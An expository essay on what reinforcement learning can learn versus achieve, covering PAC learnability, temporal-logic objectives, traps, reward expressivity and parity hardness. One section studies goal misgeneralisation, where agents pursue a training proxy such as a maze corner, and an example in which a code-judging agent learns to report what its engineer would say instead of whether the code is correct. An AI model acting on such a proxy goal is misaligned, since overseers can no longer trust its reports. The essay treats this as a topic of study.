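# Learnable Goals and Achievable Goals: What Training Can Find Among the Policies That Exist

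## What it means for a goal to be achievable, learnable or acquired

A goal is achievable when some way of behaving would reach it. It is learnable when a training process would find such a way of behaving. The difference matters in machine learning because engineers do not write a trained system's behaviour by hand. They choose a goal, score the system's attempts, and let an automatic procedure adjust the system until the scores rise. That procedure may never reach a perfect system, even if one is possible. People often merge both ideas with a separate question, which is whether a system that scores well on a goal will keep pursuing it in situations unlike those of its training.

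A standard Rubik's Cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions. In July 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge proved that every one of them can be solved in twenty moves or fewer, counting any twist of one face as a move. *God's Number is 20* describes the proof, a computation that took about 35 processor-years on machines at Google. So a perfect way of solving the cube exists. But someone who turned the faces of a scrambled cube at random, once a second, would take more than a trillion years on average to solve it. If they learned only whether the cube was solved, they would have no reason before then to prefer any turn to any other.

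People can solve the cube. Ernő Rubik took a month to find the first method, and he surely did not rely on luck. But a computer program that learns only from success is no better off than someone turning the faces at random. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) points out that a program starting from random scrambles could in theory never solve the cube, and so never receive any signal to learn from.

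### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores. The system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. Theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a Rubik's Cube, the states are the positions, the actions are the twelve quarter turns (six faces, two directions), and each turn leads to exactly one next position.

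A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It could be a lookup table, a hand-written program or a neural network.

A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step. In *CubeBench* (2025), a Rubik's Cube benchmark, the main reward is 1 for the turn that solves the cube and 0 for every other turn. Rewards like this, which give no credit for partial progress, are called sparse. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. The sum is often discounted by multiplying the reward at step i by γ^i, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Because the return can depend on chance, theorists compare policies by their expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

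*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines an objective as any function that gives a score to a complete history of states and actions. Return is one such objective. Another is "never enter the red room", which gives a score of 1 to histories that avoid the room and 0 to the rest. The definition does not require the objective to exist inside the agent.

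Most modern agents are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right action, so a common method is to let the agent act and then shift the weights to make actions that came before high returns more probable. If no attempt earns any return, this method has no successful actions to make more probable.

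### Achievable: the best value over all policies

V(π) is the expected score of policy π on some objective in some environment. The optimal value, V*, is the supremum of V(π) over all policies, meaning the smallest number that no policy's expected score exceeds. An objective is achievable when V* is high. For "solve the cube within 26 quarter turns", V* is 1, because 26 quarter turns are enough from any position.

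"All policies" includes a list of 43 quintillion positions with the best turn written beside each one, as well as policies that rely on facts the agent has no means of knowing. Jan Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that an agent can follow the optimal policy only if it knows which environment it is in, whereas V* does not depend on what the agent knows.

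A policy is ε-optimal when V(π) ≥ V* − ε, meaning its score is within ε of the best possible. This standard is relative, so it can be very easy to meet. In a maze without cheese, V* for "reach the cheese" is 0, so every policy is optimal and a learner succeeds without doing anything. A proof that training finds a near-optimal policy is therefore only interesting when V* is high.

### Learnable: probably approximately correct

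The standard definition of successful learning goes back to Leslie Valiant, who introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in 1984. Fiechter, Kearns and Singh, among others, later carried the idea over to Markov decision processes. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A learner is PAC for an objective in an environment if, after N steps of experience, it returns a policy π̂ such that

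P( V(π̂) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 training runs in 100 must end with a policy whose score is within 0.05 of the best possible. The definition includes "approximately" because finite experience gives only estimates of how the environment behaves, and "probably" because any sample can be unrepresentative.

The definition also needs a limit on N. Yang and colleagues require a bound that depends only on ε, δ, the number of states and the number of actions. It may not depend on the environment's transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. Discounted return and total reward over a fixed number of steps both meet this requirement, since the distant future hardly affects either score. With γ = 0.99, for example, rewards after step 1,000 make up less than 1/20,000 of the largest possible discounted return.

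Achievability and learnability differ in the order of their quantifiers, and a lot hangs on this. For a class of environments, the two claims are:

- Achievable: for every environment in the class, there is a policy that scores well.
- Learnable: there is one learner that, in every environment in the class, probably returns a policy close to the best.

For a goal to be achievable, the policy can differ between environments and be chosen by someone who already knows the environment, but for it to be learnable, a single learner has to succeed in whichever environment it meets.

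An example with two doors shows that a goal can be achievable without being learnable. One door leads to a steady reward, and the other leads to a room with no reward and no way out. The good door is on the left in environment L and on the right in environment R. Each environment has a perfect policy, so V* is as high as possible in both. But the agent gets only one choice and no clue about which environment it is in. Any learner picks the left door with some probability q, so it succeeds with probability q in L and 1 − q in R. The smaller of these two numbers is at most one half, so no learner can be 99% reliable in both environments.

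If the agent can start again, one trial is enough. The difficulty comes from the room with no way out, which theorists call a trap. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies traps as the main obstacle, at least for countable classes of environments. Its standard is weaker than PAC because it requires only a single policy whose value approaches the optimum in the long run, with no limit on how long this takes. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* notes that some classes have no policy that meets even this standard. Restarts do not always help. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) allow them in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, but still use a pair of nearly identical environments to prove that no learner can offer guarantees for certain objectives written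 in temporal logic.

Specialists can also get the order of the quantifiers wrong. The 2023 definition by Yang and colleagues, taken literally, requires only that for every environment there be some algorithm that succeeds. Every objective would meet this requirement, because for each environment one could pick the algorithm that ignores its data and outputs that environment's best policy. The 2021 definition requires a single algorithm that works for all environments. Both papers clearly intend this meaning, and it is the one to keep.

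### A ladder of claims

Between "a good policy exists" and "this training run will find one" there are several intermediate claims, and they fail for different reasons.

| Claim | What has to be true | The Rubik's Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable | Some policy scores well | Yes: 26 quarter turns are always enough |
| Representable | Some setting of the given network's weights computes such a policy | Depends on the network |
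| Learnable from finite data | Some learner gets there after a bounded number of trials, with unlimited computing power | Yes, but possibly after about 5 × 10^20 trials |
| Learnable in feasible time | Some learner gets there with trials and computing power that someone can afford | Yes: 44 hours in 2018 |
| Found by this training process | This network, with these starting weights, this algorithm, these environments, this reward and this budget, gets there | Almost certainly not, for trial and error from random scrambles |

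The figure of 5 × 10^20 is for a learner that knows none of the rules and treats each position as unrelated to the others. It would have to try all twelve turns in every position, which would take about 16,000 years at a billion trials a second. The number of trials is still finite, so it satisfies the PAC definition.

No single literature contains this ladder of claims. The top comes from the theory of planning and reinforcement learning, and the question of representation comes from work on what neural networks can express. The two middle claims about learning come from statistical and computational learning theory, and the bottom comes from experiments. The nearest thing to a common source is a division that teachers of deep learning use. In an MIT lecture, Jeremy Bernstein splits the subject into approximation (whether the chosen family contains a network that fits the data), optimisation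 (whether we can find that network) and generalisation (whether it does well on unseen data).

Hutter writes in *Universality of Neural Networks* that being able to represent a function, at least approximately, is a precondition for learning it. Representability is a weak claim on its own. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) formally requires only that some function in a given class give the right answer on every input, even if nobody can compute that function or discover it from data. If the class is unrestricted, this condition is always met, because the class of all functions includes one that gives every right answer.

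A network can be large enough for a task and still fail to learn it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) mentions one possible reason, which is that the loss landscape (the error that training tries to reduce, plotted against the network's weights) may be too rugged for gradient descent to find its lowest point. Such failures occur in practice with chains of functions, where each step takes the previous step's output. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), transformers, the networks behind current language models, can express these chains surprisingly easily, but experiments have repeatedly found that gradient-based training has trouble learning them.

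The claims in the ladder do not follow from one another as neatly as the table suggests. A learner that outputs lookup tables can succeed on a problem whose answer a particular small network could not represent. A training run can also succeed in one environment from an unlearnable class, as someone who guesses the left door does in environment L. Similarly, *Deep sequence models* cautions that hardness proofs typically show only that some worst-case function in a class is hard to learn, which leaves open how hard it is to learn the particular function an engineer cares about.

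### Learnability is relative to a training process

The change from "almost certainly not" to "44 hours" came from how McAleer and colleagues trained their program, since the cube was the same. The program starts from the solved cube and scrambles it with random turns, producing positions farther and farther from the solution. For each position, it tries each of the twelve possible turns, adds the reward to the network's current estimate of how good the resulting position is, and adjusts the network towards the highest of the twelve totals. Near the solved cube, looking one turn ahead reaches the real reward, so the estimates there become accurate early, and accuracy then spreads to positions farther away.

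The network was trained on about 8 billion cubes, including repeats. Combined with a search procedure that tries promising sequences of turns, it solved all 640 test cubes, each scrambled with a thousand random turns. Drawing 8 billion positions at random would have only about a one in five billion chance of including the solved one.

The method depends on having the rules of the cube, which let the program look ahead without touching a real one, and on being able to start at the goal. In many tasks, neither is possible. In a drug trial, for example, researchers can't start from a successful result and work backwards.

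*Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling* (2024) describes a method that does without the head start of sampling positions outward from the solved cube. The trained program solved 99.4% of 50,000 test cases, but this was on the 2×2×2 cube, which has fewer than four million positions. The reward can also be adjusted. *CubeBench* has an optional second reward that scores progress from 9, for a badly scrambled cube, to 54, for a solved one, so an agent gets some signal long before it succeeds.

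The statement "this goal is learnable" is incomplete without a training strategy, just as "this town is an hour away" is incomplete without a means of transport. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training strategy as the training objective, the data collection procedure, and the algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. For questions of learnability, it must also include the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training budget. The starting weights matter a great deal for language models, because reinforcement learning begins from a model that may already produce the desired behaviour occasionally.

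The same point applies to the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any goal could accompany almost any level of intelligence. The essay *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* turns this from a question about possible minds into one about what developers could realistically build.

### Scoring well and having the goal

Even if training succeeds and the policy scores close to V*, the agent may not pursue the training objective afterwards, because other objectives may fit everything that happened in training equally well.

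Suppose two robot mice are trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the upper right corner. The first goes to the upper right corner of every maze, so it always gets the cheese. The second goes wherever the cheese is, but its weak battery dies halfway through the longer mazes, so it succeeds in only 50% of runs. If the cheese is then moved to the lower left, the first mouse still goes to the upper right corner and finds nothing, while the second heads for the cheese and reaches it whenever its battery lasts. The second mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese and the first does not, even though the first had a perfect score in training.

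Real agents have behaved like the first mouse. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment with this same maze in which agents navigated competently to the usual corner and ignored the cheese. It also describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which agents had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, they still ran to the right-hand end and left the coin behind.

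The second mouse shows why a raw score is a poor measure of what an agent is pursuing. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for ability. It subtracts the score of a random policy from the agent's score, then divides the result by the same difference for an agent that fully uses its abilities. Suppose random wandering finds the cheese in 10% of mazes. The mouse with the weak battery scores 50%, the most its battery allows, so its goal-directedness is (50 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 1. A mouse with a good battery that could reach 90% but also scores 50% gets (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5. In the training mazes, though, the corner-seeking mouse also gets a 1 for cheese, so only a new situation can show that it is seeking the corner instead.

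This suggests a working definition of an agent's acquired goal as what it competently pursues in situations where the candidate goals call for different actions. Friedl and colleagues formalise the related concepts. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent is fully capable at the training objective in training but, under new conditions, is fully capable at another objective and does very badly on the original one. The definition requires capability under the new conditions because an agent that merely loses its skill, such as a mouse that spins in circles when the cheese moves, gives no evidence of a different goal.

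Their own example is closer to present-day AI. An agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" get the same score. The two give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### The objection that goals are only descriptions

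Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that there is any fact about which goal such a system has. The usual behavioural account follows Daniel Dennett, who held that we attribute a goal to something in order to predict what it will do, and that the attribution is justified as far as the predictions succeed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) turns this into a formal measure, in which a system is directed towards an objective to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising that objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective.

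Several of their arguments also involve a mouse. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. Any behaviour counts as optimal if every route through the maze has the same outcome. A goal can also be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, an end to its hunger, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. One can always add a further condition to the description of a goal, and the behaviour observed so far may fit the description with or without it.

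They think looking inside the system does not help much. A mouse can be searching for cheese while registering only "something yellow", and different systems can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it, not a property of the system.

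Much of this is right, and the working definition can simply accept it. An acquired goal in this sense is relative to a list of candidates and a set of tests. "The mouse's goal is cheese" is short for "cheese rather than the corner". Anyone who wonders about "something yellow" can add it to the list and put a yellow sponge in the maze. Mazes without cheese drop out, because the candidates do not recommend different actions there. Nothing in the definition requires that some part of the mouse stand for cheese, so the failure to find goals in raw weights does not count against it. (That experiment is thin evidence in any case, as a failed probe may only show the limits of the probe, which Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. Running the same networks on fresh data from the two tasks would probably have told them apart at once.)

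Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable settings. That practical use is enough for questions about training, because an engineer who needs the cheese won't get it if the robot heads for the corner, whether or not the robot "really" wanted the corner.

Their point about granularity does limit what testing can show. Two candidate goals that predict the same behavior in every maze tested may predict different behavior in another maze, and no finite set of mazes rules this out. It's also possible that no candidate fits. A mouse that goes to the cheese in small mazes, to the corner in large ones and back to the entrance in round ones has not acquired any of the goals on that list, so the correct answer is "none".

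## Which objectives can be learned from finitely many trials

The PAC definition allows the learner any number of trials that can be calculated beforehand. Even with this allowance, some everyday objectives cannot be learned under it, including "get to the goal eventually".

### Objectives written in temporal logic

Many tasks are easier to state in words than in rewards. It is easy to say "never drive off the road" but hard to decide how many points to deduct for each departure. Some researchers therefore state objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying how programs should behave. An LTL formula is true or false of an entire infinite history. It combines statements about single moments, such as "the pole is upright", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. The operator F means "eventually" and G means "always", so F h means "eventually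 reach h" and G ¬q means "never reach q".

The operators can also be nested. Yang and colleagues use F G up to express the classic exercise of swinging a pendulum up and holding it there. The formula means that from some moment on, the pendulum is always up.

A history scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it violates it, and the value of a policy is the probability that its history satisfies the formula. If the formula only requires reaching h eventually, a history that reaches h on the fifth step and one that reaches it on the five billionth both score 1.

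### Two environments that look alike

The 2021 proof that such objectives can be unlearnable uses two small environments, each with three states (g, h and q). The agent starts in g and has two actions, a₁ and a₂. In the first environment, a₁ moves the agent to h with probability p, and a₂ moves it to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment is the same except that a₁ can lead to q and a₂ to h. In both environments, the agent can never leave h or q.

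The objective is F h. In the first environment, the policy "always a₁" reaches h with probability one, because the chance of still being in g after n steps, (1 − p)^n, shrinks to zero. In the second, "always a₂" does the same. So V* is 1 in both environments, and the objective is fully achievable.

The learner has to find out which environment it is in, and only a move out of g gives it any information about that. Over N interactions, the chance of seeing at least one such move is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With N = 1,000 and p = one in a million, this bound is about 0.1%. In at least 99.9% of training runs, then, the learner sees no move out of g, and its data look the same in both environments.

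The learner must still return some policy. That policy's chances of reaching h in the two environments add up to exactly 1, because the step that takes the agent out of g leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. So no policy can be close to perfect in both. Memory doesn't help, because the agent sees nothing informative before it leaves g, and by then the outcome is fixed. Restarting solves the problem of the two doors after one trial, but here it gives only another chance of size p.

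For any particular p, enough trials will do. Yang and colleagues show that a learner with failure probability δ needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

interactions. With δ = 0.01 and p = one in a million, this is about 3.9 million. With p = one in a billion, it is 3.9 billion. But N may not depend on p, which can be as small as one likes, so no N is large enough. This remains true even if the learner can jump to any state and try any action there.

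They also ran existing algorithms on this pair of environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Someone who runs such an algorithm without knowing p can't tell whether it has already succeeded or still needs many more samples.

The general theorem is that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some horizon H, the first H steps of any history determine whether it satisfies the formula. "Reach h within 100 steps" is finitary. "Eventually reach h" is not, because a finite history can confirm it but never refute it. "Never reach q" is not finitary either, because a finite history can refute it but never confirm it.

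The proof covers every other non-finitary formula by using a property they all share. For each one, there is a history that repeats a loop forever. Either this history satisfies the formula and leaving the loop in a certain way, after any number of rounds, would violate it, or the reverse is true. Yang and colleagues build longer versions of their two environments around this loop, so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h. The lower bound on N therefore applies to these formulas too.

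### Scores that the distant future cannot change much

Most objectives in reinforcement learning are not LTL formulas, and many have scores other than 0 and 1. The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues shows that any objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. This means that for every tolerance ε there is a horizon H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

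The objective "eventually reach h" fails this condition. For any H, a history that has stayed in g for H steps scores 1 if it enters h on the next step and 0 if it never enters h.

The proof uses the horizon to turn an infinite problem into a finite one:

1. Choose H so that whatever happens after step H changes the score by at most ε/3.
2. Replace the objective with one that reads only the first H steps and fills in the rest with some fixed state and action, repeated forever.
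3. Build a new environment in which each partial history counts as a separate state. Give no reward before step H, and then one reward equal to the score of the history.
4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for total reward over a fixed number of steps, until its policy is probably within ε/3 of the best.

Cutting off the future may overrate the learned policy by ε/3 and underrate the best policy by ε/3, and the algorithm's own shortfall accounts for the last third. (The paper works with ε/2, because it counts the cut-off error only once. The slip makes no difference to the theorem.)

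Discounted reward meets the condition. If each reward lies between 0 and r, the rewards from step H onward add at most rγ^H/(1 − γ) to the return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this bound first falls below 1% of the largest possible return at H = 459.

An objective is computable if a program can calculate its score to any required accuracy. The program must produce each approximation after reading only finitely many steps, so the objective is uniformly continuous. The program can also be used to find H, so every computable objective can be learned by an algorithm that someone could write.

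This algorithm can be written down, but it is far from practical to run. With ten states, four actions and a horizon of 459, there are about 10^735 partial histories, and step 3 treats each as a separate state. Ordinary discounted reward avoids this growth because the agent needs to remember only the current state. For an arbitrary objective with the same horizon, the theorem guarantees only that the number of trials is finite.

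Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues describe an objective that gives 0 to a single history, abaabaaab..., in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and gives 1 to every other history. The objective is not continuous at that history, because another history can match it for any number of steps before departing from it. But producing that history requires counting ever higher, which a policy without memory cannot do in an environment with finitely many states. Any such policy scores 1, so a learner can return one without running a trial. The example is contrived, and Yang and colleagues conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, of the learnable objectives in the literature.

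### What a deadline or a known probability changes

The impossibility theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds in every environment, so a learner may still succeed in most environments of practical interest.

Excluding the environments that rule out a guarantee can restore it. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand. Then 4,603 attempts in state g are enough for a 99% chance of seeing the agent leave it, and one departure identifies the environment. Researchers have had PAC algorithms for this case since 2014.

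A lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities has to come from outside the trials, because a possible transition may be too rare to have occurred in them. In a board game played with two dice, the rules provide the bound, since no roll has a probability below 1 in 36. It is hard to see who could confidently provide one for a robot in a warehouse.

The other way is to change the objective, most simply by adding a deadline. "Reach h within 1,000 steps" is finitary and therefore learnable. But when p is one in a million, even the best policy reaches h by that deadline in only about 0.1% of runs. Every policy is then within 0.05 of the best, so the learner passes the test without learning anything. A deadline of five million steps would make the task worthwhile again, because the best policy would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the learner would again need millions of trials.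 A deadline is still useful because it lets the designer calculate in advance how many trials are needed, but it doesn't make the rare transition any easier to find.

Discounting works in a similar way and can also change which policy is best. With γ = 0.99, a route that is certain to reach h after 200 steps is worth 0.99^200, or about 0.13, while a gamble with a 50% chance of reaching h on the next step, and no chance after that, is worth about 0.5. A learner that maximises discounted reward takes the gamble, even though the long route is better for someone who wants to reach h eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no translation of "reach the target" into discounted reward preserves the best or nearly best policies in general.

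Their own method keeps the original objective but gives up the advance guarantee. Stage k of the algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k and aims for an error and a failure probability of 1/2^k each. In early stages the assumption may be false and the resulting policy may be worthless, but as 1/2^k shrinks, the assumption eventually becomes true and the PAC guarantee holds. Because there are only finitely many deterministic policies without memory, there is a gap between the best and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy has to be optimal. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy that the algorithm returns is optimal.

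If p is one in a million in the two environments above, the assumption first becomes true at stage 20, because 2^20 is just over a million. Nobody running the algorithm would know that the assumption had become true at that stage.

The experiments also show that an algorithm can find a good policy well before it can confirm that the policy is good. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one of these, the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the value of its policy did not begin to converge until about stage 16. For such benchmarks, the worst-case theory is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to find a good policy, though it is a better guide to how long it takes to confirm that the policy is good.

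*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) presents a method with the opposite tradeoff. The method bounds how far behaviour is from optimal after a finite number of episodes, but it needs a known minimum transition probability to learn which transitions are possible. Majumdar and colleagues object that guarantees about the limit don't describe performance during learning. Palasamudram and colleagues reply that an algorithm can be free of regret in this sense and still return bad policies infinitely often. Both objections are correct, and a user has to decide which weakness matters less.

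### When a mistake cannot be undone

All of these learners can restart. An agent that gets only one run faces the problem of the two doors, where it cannot undo a wrong first choice, however long it continues.

Theorists have looked for a weaker standard that such an agent could still meet. The main candidate is asymptotic optimality, which requires that the agent's expected future reward approach the best possible from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives no reward afterward meets this standard, because nothing better is possible from that position. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the standard drives agents into traps, since any trap might contain a large hidden reward.

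Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent must keep trying everything forever if it is to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Suppose the agent keeps meeting the same kind of situation and has tried some risky action in it fifty times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives maximal reward forever after the fifty-first try. If the agent never makes that try, it falls far short of the optimum in that environment. But if each try carries at least a fixed chance of destruction, the chance of surviving endless tries is zero. At 1% per try, fewer than one agent in a hundred survives 500 tries.

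The theorem concludes that such an agent will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, which the paper calls incapacitation. It assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever. One of its three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a possibility he never ruled out because he never tried it.

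The theorem's conclusion holds for an agent that needs a guarantee of finding the best policy in every computable environment. An agent that weighs environments by their probability can reasonably stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always pays 1/2. A second action either never pays or pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts out 50% confident of "never" and discounts with γ = 0.9. At the start, it expects to gain more than it loses by trying the second action. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, its confidence in "never" is about 99%, and it would expect to lose more than it gained from another try. The agent therefore gives up for good, possibly one step before the payments begin. Stopping makes it safer but leaves it with no guarantee of finding the best policy.

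Help from outside can replace some of the dangerous exploration. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can ask what a mentor would do in the current situation. The agent can also apply the advice to similar situations, though less reliably the more they differ. Under standard assumptions, its average shortfall per step relative to the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. This holds without restarts and with infinitely many states. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), guaranteed only that the agent avoids catastrophe and left open whether it could also earn a high reward.

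The guarantee improves slowly with more steps. If states vary along n dimensions, the bound on total shortfall after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10, the bound on average shortfall per step falls like T^(−1/22), so reducing it to a tenth takes 10^22 times as many steps. Real performance may be much better than the bound. Success is also now measured against the mentor's policy instead of the best policy, so if the mentor would choose the wrong door, the agent will too.

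### Objectives that no Markov reward expresses

To train an agent on an objective, people must first express it in a form the learning algorithm can use, usually a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising expected total reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of this idea and found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

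A small example, adapted from theirs, has an agent that moves back and forth between two rooms whatever it does. In each room it presses a red or a blue button. The task is to use different colours in the two rooms, and either way round is fine. If the agent has no memory, there are four deterministic policies: RB, BR, RR and BB. The return of each is an amount for the button in the first room plus an amount for the button in the second. It follows that

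V(RB) + V(BR) = V(RR) + V(BB),

because both sides add up the same four amounts. If RB and BR were each better than both RR and BB, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward puts the two acceptable policies above the two unacceptable ones.

The obstacle disappears if the state also records which button the agent pressed last, because the designer can then reward changing colour. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify exactly which preferences a reward can express. If the reward may depend on the entire history, it can express any preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. A Markov reward also requires a fifth axiom, that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength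 of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step and is never negative. The button task violates this axiom because the designer prefers blue to red after red, but red to blue after blue, and a factor that is never negative cannot reverse a preference.

Some goals violate even the first four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number cannot represent goals whose outcomes are incomparable or have no common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives and tasks where risk matters as well as the average.

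Inexpressible tasks also occur outside special constructions. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some that no reward could express. Given a task and a fully known environment, a fast algorithm can either produce a suitable reward or establish that none exists. The environment must be known because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so the order of the quantifiers matters here as it does for learnability.

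A task can be learnable but not expressible by a Markov reward, or the reverse. When scored on histories, "press different colours in the first two rooms" is settled after two steps, so it is finitary and learnable, but no Markov reward on the original states expresses it. In the three-state environments, an undiscounted Markov reward of 1 for entering h expresses "eventually reach h", but that task is not learnable.

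## Functions a network can represent but gradient descent does not find

The objective "eventually reach h" is unlearnable because no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. Training can also fail when a small network can represent the function and a few dozen examples contain the information needed to identify it, and parity is the standard example.

A lamp has 30 switches, but only some of them work. Flipping a working switch turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. The lamp is off when every switch is down, so it is on exactly when an odd number of working switches are up. A learner sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is on for each, and must predict the lamp's state for new settings. The general problem has d switches, or bits, and the learner must find the parity of a hidden set S of them.

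Algebra solves this quickly. Let v₁ be 1 if switch 1 works the lamp and 0 if it doesn't, and so on. Suppose there are only three switches. With 1 and 2 up the lamp is on, so v₁ + v₂ is odd. With 2 and 3 up it is off, so v₂ + v₃ is even. With only 2 up it is on, so v₂ is 1. It follows that v₁ is 0 and v₃ is 1. Gaussian elimination is the systematic version of this method, and it needs about d examples and d³ steps of arithmetic. For 30 switches, 40 random examples settle the hidden set about 99.9% of the time. (The method relies on every label being right. Parity with occasional wrong labels is much harder, and theorists use it to build problems in which exploration is hard.)

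A small network can represent the answer too. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a construction with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 units, so 31 units are enough for 30 switches. Each unit receives the number of working switches that are up, and the units' outputs combine into a zigzag function of that number, which separates odd counts from even ones.

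Gradient descent does not find these weights. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10d hidden units, far more than necessary, on the parities of randomly chosen sets. Accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. This training process therefore fails on a problem that another learner can solve with a practical amount of data and computing power.

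### Why the gradient carries so little information

Let h_S(x) be +1 if an even number of the switches in S are up in setting x, and −1 if an odd number are. For two different sets S and T, the switches in both sets cancel out of the product of h_S and h_T, which leaves the parity of the switches in only one set. At least one switch is in only one set, and in a random setting it is up half the time, whatever the others do. The product therefore averages zero, so the two parities are uncorrelated. A learner that has identified 29 of 30 working switches still predicts the lamp no better than chance, so it gets no sign that it is close.

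Now let p(x) be the network's output, and let the training error be half the average of (p(x) − h_S(x))². Write g(x) for the rate at which p(x) changes when one particular weight increases. The gradient with respect to that weight is

E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h_S(x) g(x)],

where E is the average over all settings. Only the second term depends on which switches work the lamp, and it is the correlation between g and the parity of S.

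There are 2^d possible sets, and their parities are uncorrelated with each other, so they behave like perpendicular axes in a space of 2^d dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to E[g(x)²], so the average squared correlation is E[g(x)²]/2^d. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove more generally that if the candidate targets are uncorrelated, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/(number of targets), where G² bounds the average squared length of the network's own gradient. Extra layers or units may change G, but they don't change the number of targets.

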